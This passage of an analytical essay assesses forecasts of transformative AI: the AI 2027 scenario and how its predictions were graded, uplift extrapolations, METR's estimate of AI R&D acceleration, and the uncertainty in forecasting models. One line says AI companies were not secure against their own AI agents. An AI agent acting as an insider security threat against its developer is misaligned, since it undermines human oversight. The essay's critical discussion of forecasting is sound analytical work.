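The one they trusted most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolated the uplift minus 1. If U is the uplift today, D the time in which U − 1 doubles, and A the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives, the wait is

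D × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo put the starting uplift (U) at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 (D) at 5 months, and the target uplift (A) at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, it would reach 19 in May 2028.

Changing one input at a time, using other values that the group mentions, gives:

| Input changed | Wait |
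|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Threshold of 32x | 25 months |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 months |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 33 months |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 44 months |

This improves on time horizons in one respect, because people can disagree about whether an Automated Coder means an uplift of 20 or 32 without moving the date much. But the date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4x.

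The doubling time also relies on employees' reports of uplift, which had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. According to the AI Futures Project, correcting for an unusually strong model gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo used 5 months partly out of respect for colleagues who believed growth was slower. If employees always exaggerate to the same degree, the doubling time is unaffected, but the earlier survey's figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later survey's was a geometric mean.

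The third method extrapolates revenue. Revenue at the leading AI company had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The forecasters guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, then estimated when its revenue would reach that level. They lowered the growth rate because they expected a slowdown soon.

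### Whether three methods agreed

All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently", and this made him slightly more confident. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce.

The measurements are partly independent, since METR's tests, employee surveys and company accounts are largely unrelated. But the same model converts each method's estimate of the effective compute required into a date. If that model is wrong about how fast effective compute will grow, or how much AI will accelerate research, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

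The same people also chose the inputs. Each method needs a threshold that nobody has observed, whether an uplift, a time horizon or a level of revenue. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder in 2028 has a sense of how capable AI will be by then, and can choose all three thresholds to match without doing any arithmetic. The group acknowledged that it might have been "subconsciously biased" towards its existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift inputs. The agreement between the methods would be stronger evidence if three people had each set one threshold independently.

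Kokotajlo mentioned a fourth method, comparing the pace of real events with the *AI 2027* story and extrapolating, that gave nearly the same answer. He had led the writing of the story, so this was not an independent check on his judgement either. Kelvin's estimates of the ages of the Earth and the Sun had also agreed with each other, though both were far too low.

### Grading the scenario

The story's great advantage over most forecasts from first principles is that it contains many dated predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to the story. A pace of 50 per cent means that progress took twice as long as in the story.

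They put the overall pace at about 65 per cent, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but they considered that a worse guide. In August 2026, with newer data and without some of the oldest predictions, they raised the figure to between 70 and 90 per cent.

The results varied widely. In the story, AI scored 85 per cent on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. Growth in computation was mostly on schedule. Time horizons advanced at 104 per cent of the pace implied by a typical run of the original model for a world moving at the story's speed, but at only 66 per cent of the pace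 implied by the curve on the mistaken graph. Many people judged the forecast by that graph, which did not show the model's actual prediction.

AI 2027's descriptions of AI products held up well. As it predicted, companies in 2025 advertised agents as personal assistants, but few people adopted them, while coding agents changed how programmers worked. The AI Futures Project considers the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate.

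The scenario's section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, China's government brings its AI companies together and makes acquiring computing power a high priority, but there was no sign of this by August. The leading American company also has security good enough to stop organised criminals and disgruntled employees. The forecasters doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that standard, since neither was secure against its own AI agents. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. A single figure for the pace of progress does not reflect these errors, which matter to readers who want to know how governments and voters will react.

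An overall pace can still be converted into dates. The story's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that the rest of the story is right apart from its speed, but nobody has tested the rest. The 2025 predictions about revenue and benchmarks mostly extended existing trends, and someone who thought that AI would automate coding and then stall for twenty years could have made the same ones. Their good grades are evidence that the forecasters understand how AI companies are developing, but little evidence about whether superintelligence follows within a year of an Automated Coder.

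### The November update

METR's November study of Anthropic gave some evidence about the first stage of that takeoff. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that the pace of progress on well-defined tasks had doubled, and tentatively attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

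Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This figure is 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). It put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. In August the forecasters had thought AI's contribution to research was much further behind the scenario than any other capabilities-related measure they tracked.

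Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had implied a chance of less than 4 per cent of an acceleration that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder, and a company that reached it would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028.

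The forecasters reached the 2027 date in several ways. Most were simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also took the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was accelerating progress by about the observed amount. In these, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027, but such futures had been very unlikely under the model. Filtering the runs is a sensible correction if wrong inputs caused the mismatch, but if the cause was a structural error, the remaining runs may have matched the measurement for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

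Their new view is closer to the original model's median of August 2027 than to the corrected median of November 2029. The arrival of a superhuman coder in 2027 would not show that the original calculation was sound, because its date depended partly on a bug.

Much also depends on METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x across different ways of analysing the benchmarks and drops to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a 1.4-fold acceleration, it contributes about 1.3x. Readers cannot easily check which figure is best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

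In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts METR's findings, which he had at first largely endorsed. He thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computation for experiments as they became more productive. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation for faster progress, but had not ruled out faster growth in experimental computation. He calculates that if experimental computation grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

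He also distrusts what employees say about uplift. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep current models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. He infers a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The full effect of AI is probably larger, because the question compared current models with an older one instead of with no AI, but the answer is still hard to reconcile with a speed-up of 7 or 12 times. The same doubt applies to the surveys behind the August uplift model.

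Others accepted the direction of the change but not its size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving.

Tadepalli's most important objection concerns what happens after AI research is automated. In the AI Futures Model, once there is a superhuman AI researcher, more of the same kind of progress leads to AI that outperforms experts in every field. People who expect a long wait usually dispute this step. They argue that developers will need data from medicine, business and other fields that nobody can collect quickly, however good the research is. METR's report should not change their minds, because it studied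 how fast one company improves its models, mostly on tasks with clear answers. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would confirm the forecasters' account up to that point, and the speed of progress afterwards would be the first real test of the rest of their account.

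## What the cases share and how such forecasts can be used

The table below compares the nine cases. "Out of distribution" means outside the range of cases or values used to build or test the method.

| Case | Method | What was out of distribution | Kind of error | Direction of error | Could anyone have caught it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin's age of the Earth | Explicit model | How deep rock behaves over 100 million years | Structural: no convection | Far too young | Partly. Perry showed that the upper limit was unsafe |
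| Technology costs | Trend extrapolation | Little, for technologies like those tested | Random shocks and misjudged trends | Both ways | Hindcasts showed the typical size |
| AGI from reference classes | Base rates and growth curves | AGI, which has no close precedent | Unknown for AGI; structural for the 1960 population curve | Unknown for AGI; population grew more slowly than forecast | Nobody has run the hindcast Davidson proposed |
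| Bio Anchors | Explicit model | Progress at the frontier, judged from small image classifiers | Parameter: the rate and limit of algorithmic progress | Growth too slow, so dates probably too late | Yes. Two critics questioned the rate |
| Yudkowsky's objection | First-principles reasoning | Networks well beyond GPT-3 | Structural: expected larger networks to stall | Too pessimistic about scaling | Only by training larger networks |
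| Other first-principles forecasts | First-principles reasoning | Later systems that developers had improved | Structural: missed obstacles, or ways round them | Both ways | Sometimes, by testing the key assumption |
| Experts and superforecasters | Judgement | Unusually fast AI progress | Misjudged pace | Too slow on AI, too fast on hydrogen and carbon capture | Partly, by trusting measured trends more |
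| METR's time horizons | Trend extrapolation | Tasks longer than METR had measured | Parameter: the older growth rate; perhaps structural for long tasks | Older trend too slow | The rate, partly; the meaning of long horizons, no |
| *AI 2027* | Explicit model and dated scenario | AI that does most AI research | Bugs, and a growth curve with little support | Scenario somewhat too fast overall | Outside reviewers found the bugs within months |

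No forecasting method was reliable in every case. Forecasts did best when they stayed close to something people measured regularly, such as the price of solar panels or next year's time horizon. Forecasting a date for transformative AI also required assuming a threshold that nobody has observed, so a good record of forecasting the measurement is only weak evidence that the date is right.

Most of the AI forecasts predicted progress that was too slow, as Todd also found. This is not enough reason to move every remaining forecast earlier. The cases are not independent, because a single surprise, the speed at which language models improved, explains much of the error. They also mostly concern the pace of measured progress, not the thresholds.

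The last column probably makes the errors look easier to catch than they were. Perry, Nostalgebraist and titotal found real faults, but readers at the time also had to weigh objections that later failed, including Nostalgebraist's main one.

### Model-land

Thompson and Smith (2019) explain in *Escape from model-land* how a model's probabilities can differ from real ones. Model-land is their name for an imaginary world in which the model is exactly right. If a tenth of a simulation's runs reach TAI by 2031, the chance of TAI by 2031 in model-land is 10 per cent. Anyone who presents that figure as the real chance assumes that the model's structure is perfect.

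The task determines how far anyone can test that judgement. In what Thompson and Smith call weather-like tasks, forecasters use the same model repeatedly and compare its forecasts with what happens. A weather service that issues a forecast every six hours has about 7,300 to score after five years. In climate-like tasks, the outcome comes long after the model has gone out of use, and there may be only one forecast.

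Forecasting the cost of an established technology resembles weather forecasting, since researchers have scored thousands of hindcasts, while forecasting TAI resembles climate forecasting. Forecasting METR's time horizon a year ahead falls in between, because new results arrive every few months, but METR changes its tasks and developers change how they build AI.

A model that works at short range may be useless at long range. Meteorologists could run a detailed weather model a year ahead, but its forecast would be less informative than the record of past temperatures for that time of year. They know this because they can score forecasts at every range. Nobody knows how many years ahead a model of AI progress remains useful, and there is no record of past arrivals of transformative AI to use instead.

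A model also cannot help forecast the effects of a cause it leaves out. Thompson and Smith call such an effect a "Big Surprise" when it turns out to matter. Their example is the family of economic models that many central banks used before the 2008 financial crisis. These models had no financial sector, so they may well have been unable to produce a banking collapse. Adding the missing part after each surprise does not make the next forecast trustworthy, because another part may be missing.

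Part of their argument against models applies less directly to AI. They show that in a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, a slight mistake in the equations eventually makes even the best probability forecast badly wrong. Most TAI models use smooth growth formulas, in which a slight mistake usually moves the forecast date only slightly. The superexponential curve in the *AI 2027* model was an exception, since a small change in how fast its doubling times shortened could move the date by years.

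Thompson and Smith see two ways out of model-land. In weather-like tasks, forecasters can test the model repeatedly on new cases. In climate-like tasks, experts can estimate how likely the model is to fail. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013. Its models gave a central 90 per cent range for global temperature in 2100, but its experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside that range.

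AI forecasters could do the same. Someone whose model gives a 90 per cent range of 2030 to 2070 could put a third of the probability outside it, but would still have to decide how much belongs before 2030 and how much after 2070. Climate scientists can base such a judgement partly on how well their models reproduce the past climate. AI forecasters have much less to go on, so even two thirds may be too much probability to put inside the range.

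### Allowing for an unsound argument

A simple formula shows how such doubts should change a forecast. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed it for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. If X is the event and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

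A report can provide only P(X|A), the chance of X if the argument is sound. P(X|¬A) is the chance of X if the argument is unsound, and P(¬A) is the chance that it is unsound. An argument counts as sound here if it is accurate enough for the question, even if it is not exactly true.

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when the report is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

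Ord and colleagues say that this correction hardly matters when the estimate is moderately high, and that it might change 10 per cent to 10.001. That is true if a flaw is very unlikely, but TAI models are much more likely to be flawed than a careful physics calculation. Suppose that a model gives a 10 per cent chance of TAI by a certain date. A reader thinks the model is 60 per cent likely to be sound, and would put the chance at 30 per cent without it. The reader's estimate should be

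0.10 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18

or 18 per cent. Two thirds of this comes from the case in which the model is unsound. If the modeller did more work and halved the model's figure to 5 per cent, the reader's estimate would fall only to 15 per cent. If the reader changed the 30 per cent to 10 per cent, it would fall to 10.

Doubt about a model can lower an estimate as well as raise it. If the model had given 80 per cent, the same reader would end up at 60. In both cases, doubt moves the estimate towards what the reader would believe without the model, which has to come from another source, such as a base rate, a survey or a different model.

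Strictly, the 30 per cent should be the chance of TAI given that the model has failed, which depends on how it failed. TAI is likely to come sooner than Cotra thought if Bio Anchors is wrong because algorithms improve faster than she assumed, but it will probably come later if the model is wrong because no attainable amount of computation is enough. A reader who suspects one of these faults more than the other should raise or lower the 30 per cent accordingly.

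Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by dividing the argument into a background theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. If the theory has a 90 per cent chance of being adequate, the model a 75 per cent chance given that theory, and the calculations a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the whole argument has a 61 per cent chance of being sound. Nobody can measure these chances for a TAI forecast, but mistakes are common enough in other work to rule out great confidence. Audits have found errors in about 88 per cent of spreadsheets in real use, and one sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws in roughly 11 per cent of its statistical results, though many such errors are too small to matter.

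Models can fail even when the theory is well understood and the stakes are high. In 1954 American physicists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, which contributed most of the energy.

Kelvin's estimate was wrong mainly because it left out convection, which physicists already understood. Ord and colleagues count it as a failure of theory because nobody in his day knew about radioactivity, but by their own definitions it was mostly a failure of the model. The distinction matters because a contemporary could find a mistake in the model, as Perry did.

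### Which checks catch which errors

A sensitivity analysis catches wrong input values if the modeller varies enough of them. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander suggests that a formal analysis might have shown how much Cotra's forecast depended on algorithmic progress if she had given the rate of that progress a range of values. But that would have worked only if she had also varied her limit on total progress. No sensitivity analysis would have revealed a structural error like Kelvin's.

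Hindcasts identify rules that would have failed in the past and show how large the errors usually are. They can also expose coding mistakes, as titotal's test of the *AI 2027* model did. But a hindcast cannot distinguish between curves that match over the past and diverge later, and it cannot show in advance that the process will change.

Outside reviewers can find miscalculations, undocumented choices and missing causes, especially if they know things the modellers don't. Ord and colleagues recommend having a "blue team" make the estimate and a "red team" attack it. But review can be slow. An American particle accelerator ran for five years relying on a safety argument with a serious gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but nobody would be alive to notice if it had not. The researchers who found the gap corrected for it and still concluded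 that the risk was tiny.

Using several models guards against a fault in any one of them. If two models each have a 40 per cent chance of being unsound and their faults are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 16 per cent. If they share a doubtful assumption, that chance can remain close to 40 per cent. Cotra's anchors had this weakness, as did the three methods in the August 2026 update to the *AI 2027* forecasts.

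Physicists who assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Europe, combined arguments more effectively. They first argued that any black holes it made would quickly decay. In case that was wrong, they argued that stable black holes would probably keep an electric charge. In case that was wrong too, they used the survival of dense stars to show that stable, neutral black holes could not consume the Earth within its natural lifetime. A TAI forecaster could similarly work out what to expect if computation turned out not to determine when TAI arrives.

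Dated intermediate predictions can show, years before the final outcome, that a forecast has the pace of progress wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo now use the grades for *AI 2027*'s predictions as an additional way to forecast. Such predictions are most useful when people with different long-run views disagree about them. The benchmark questions in the AI Digest survey did not divide people by long-run view, so the results did little to show whose view was right.

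### What AGI forecasting lacks

Few TAI forecasts have gone through all of these checks. Sarma and colleagues report that nobody has systematically replicated Bio Anchors or Davidson's later model, and that only a few people build such models. In climate science and economics, by contrast, many competing groups have refined their models over decades. Older AI forecasts are little help either, because most were informal and had vague targets. An analysis of 95 of them found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from failed past predictions.

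The tests that forecasters use to track progress also have problems. Models may have seen some of the questions in training, and high scores on old tests leave little room to measure further improvement. AI companies are sometimes involved in the tests. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

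Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Gordon Moore said that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chipmakers knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. Investors who expect AGI soon may pay for the data centres that bring it closer, while a government that expects it soon may pass laws that delay it. This makes forecasts harder to score, since a forecast may come true partly because people acted on it.

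Sarma and colleagues rate growth in computation, capital investment and the general move towards earlier forecasts as highly robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and specific dates as low. These ratings reflect how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how well it has predicted anything. The high rating for the move towards earlier forecasts may be too generous, because forecasters have been watching the same AI systems and reading one another's work. Sarma and colleagues warn that people in such communities can make the same mistakes.

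The review's proposals include independent replications, rival models with different structures, and frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months. There is some evidence that feedback helps. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, although superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Sarma and colleagues concede that most of their proposals would take effect too late if AGI arrives within a few years.

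### Acting on a flawed forecast

People have to make decisions before anyone can build better models. titotal did not object to rough models as an exercise, but he had seen people base life decisions on *AI 2027*. He thought its story and graphs made a weak model look like rigorous research. He advised people to make plans that can withstand extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that would turn out badly if the forecast were wrong.

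One reader who admired titotal's technical criticism replied that ignoring the forecast is also a bet, because anyone who carries on as before implicitly assumes that the next few decades will resemble the last few. The reader had found people saving less, putting off having children or leaving university to work on AI safety, and considered these reasonable hedges that would do no irreversible damage. But putting off having children can be irreversible, since some people who wait will be unable to have them later.

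The reader also doubted that one plan can suit every date. In AI policy, someone who expects AGI within a few years might look for a government job right away, while someone who expects it in thirty years might first spend a long time gaining expertise. A compromise between the two could work badly in either case.

Lifland and Kokotajlo defended their model as, unfortunately, the best available, and challenged critics to produce a better one. Thompson and Smith reject that kind of defence, calling it "a nonsense" to use a misleading forecast just because nothing better exists. Working with humanitarian organisations, they found that forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan were reliable several days ahead, early enough to release money and protect people. When a forecast contains almost no information, they would tell the organisations to disregard it and decide on social, economic and practical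 grounds.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) instead stresses that people often have no choice but to use rough probabilities. It compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. This position is compatible with Thompson and Smith's advice to discard a particular model, because someone who does so will still need some view of how likely TAI is by a given date if a decision depends on it.

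Often the decision does not depend on a precise figure. Suppose a precaution costs £1,000 and would save £10,000 if TAI arrived by a certain date. It is worth taking if the chance is above 10 per cent, so the reader who arrived at 18 per cent should take it, and so should someone who ignored the model and stayed at 30. If the precaution would save only £4,000, the chance has to be above 25 per cent. The reader at 18 per cent should then decline and the one at 30 should accept, so the decision depends on how far to trust the model.

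### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some people mistakenly conclude that everything will be fine because nobody can predict what will happen. Alexander named this fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels, that human extinction from AI was only one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead with AI.

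Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would conclude that it was harmless just because they could not predict what it would do. Listing a hundred possible reasons for the visit would not reduce the chance of an attack to 1 per cent, because the possibilities are not equally likely. Base rates do not settle the matter either. No major invention has wiped out humanity, but by Alexander's count more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times.

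Cowen also warned that long chains of argument can make events seem more predictable than they are. Thompson and Smith make a similar point about elaborate models. This is a good reason to be less confident in any detailed forecast, but it does not justify confidence that nothing will happen.

Even a very uncertain forecaster has to assume how the probability of TAI arriving is spread over time. Alexander suggests that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50 per cent, but this does not work for dates. Giving 50 per cent to both TAI by 2030 and TAI by 2040 would mean there was no chance of it arriving in the years between.

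The same fallacy appeared in reactions to Bio Anchors. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, many critics noticed that the model could be wrong and kept believing that AI was far away. The model was wrong, but its main error made TAI look too distant. Concluding from a model's faults that TAI must be close would be just as mistaken. Alexander treats such forecasts as small updates that somewhat reduce near-total uncertainty.

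### Planning for several dates

Another option is to publish no number. A commenter in the debate over Bio Anchors recalled that in 2015 he had to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre composites in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, so he convinced his managers that no estimate would be useful. His report explained why and set out ways the market might develop and how to respond to each.

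Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. Governments could prepare for several possible AGI arrival dates, just as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Some preparations are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems. The usefulness of others depends on the date. Strict safety rules that take effect immediately make most sense if AGI is near, while waiting to see how jobs change makes more sense if it is far off.

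The review also matches policies to the evidence that should prompt them. Security measures should be based on what AI can do in tests before release, because a dangerous ability matters as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, but governments need to set up the programmes years in advance.

Planners can also agree on developments that would make them reconsider. The review's examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and automating more than half of AI research. METR's November 2026 result of about a working week is not far from the first example. But the review cautions against relying on automatic triggers, because AI has already passed several milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy has not changed much in response.

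Planners who prepare for several dates still need probabilities when the plans compete for money. If a government cannot fully prepare for both 2030 and 2050, the way it divides its budget implies a view about which date matters more. If it publishes no estimate, other people will find it harder to challenge that view or check it later. Leaving out probabilities works best when the same actions would be sensible for any plausible date.

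Even an accurate date may not help someone choose what to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government that knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the date would move under different policies or levels of investment. An explicit model suits this purpose because a user can change the level of investment and run it again. But the new forecast depends on whether the model has the right causes, and accurate forecasts do not establish that, as comparing Moore's law with Wright's law showed.
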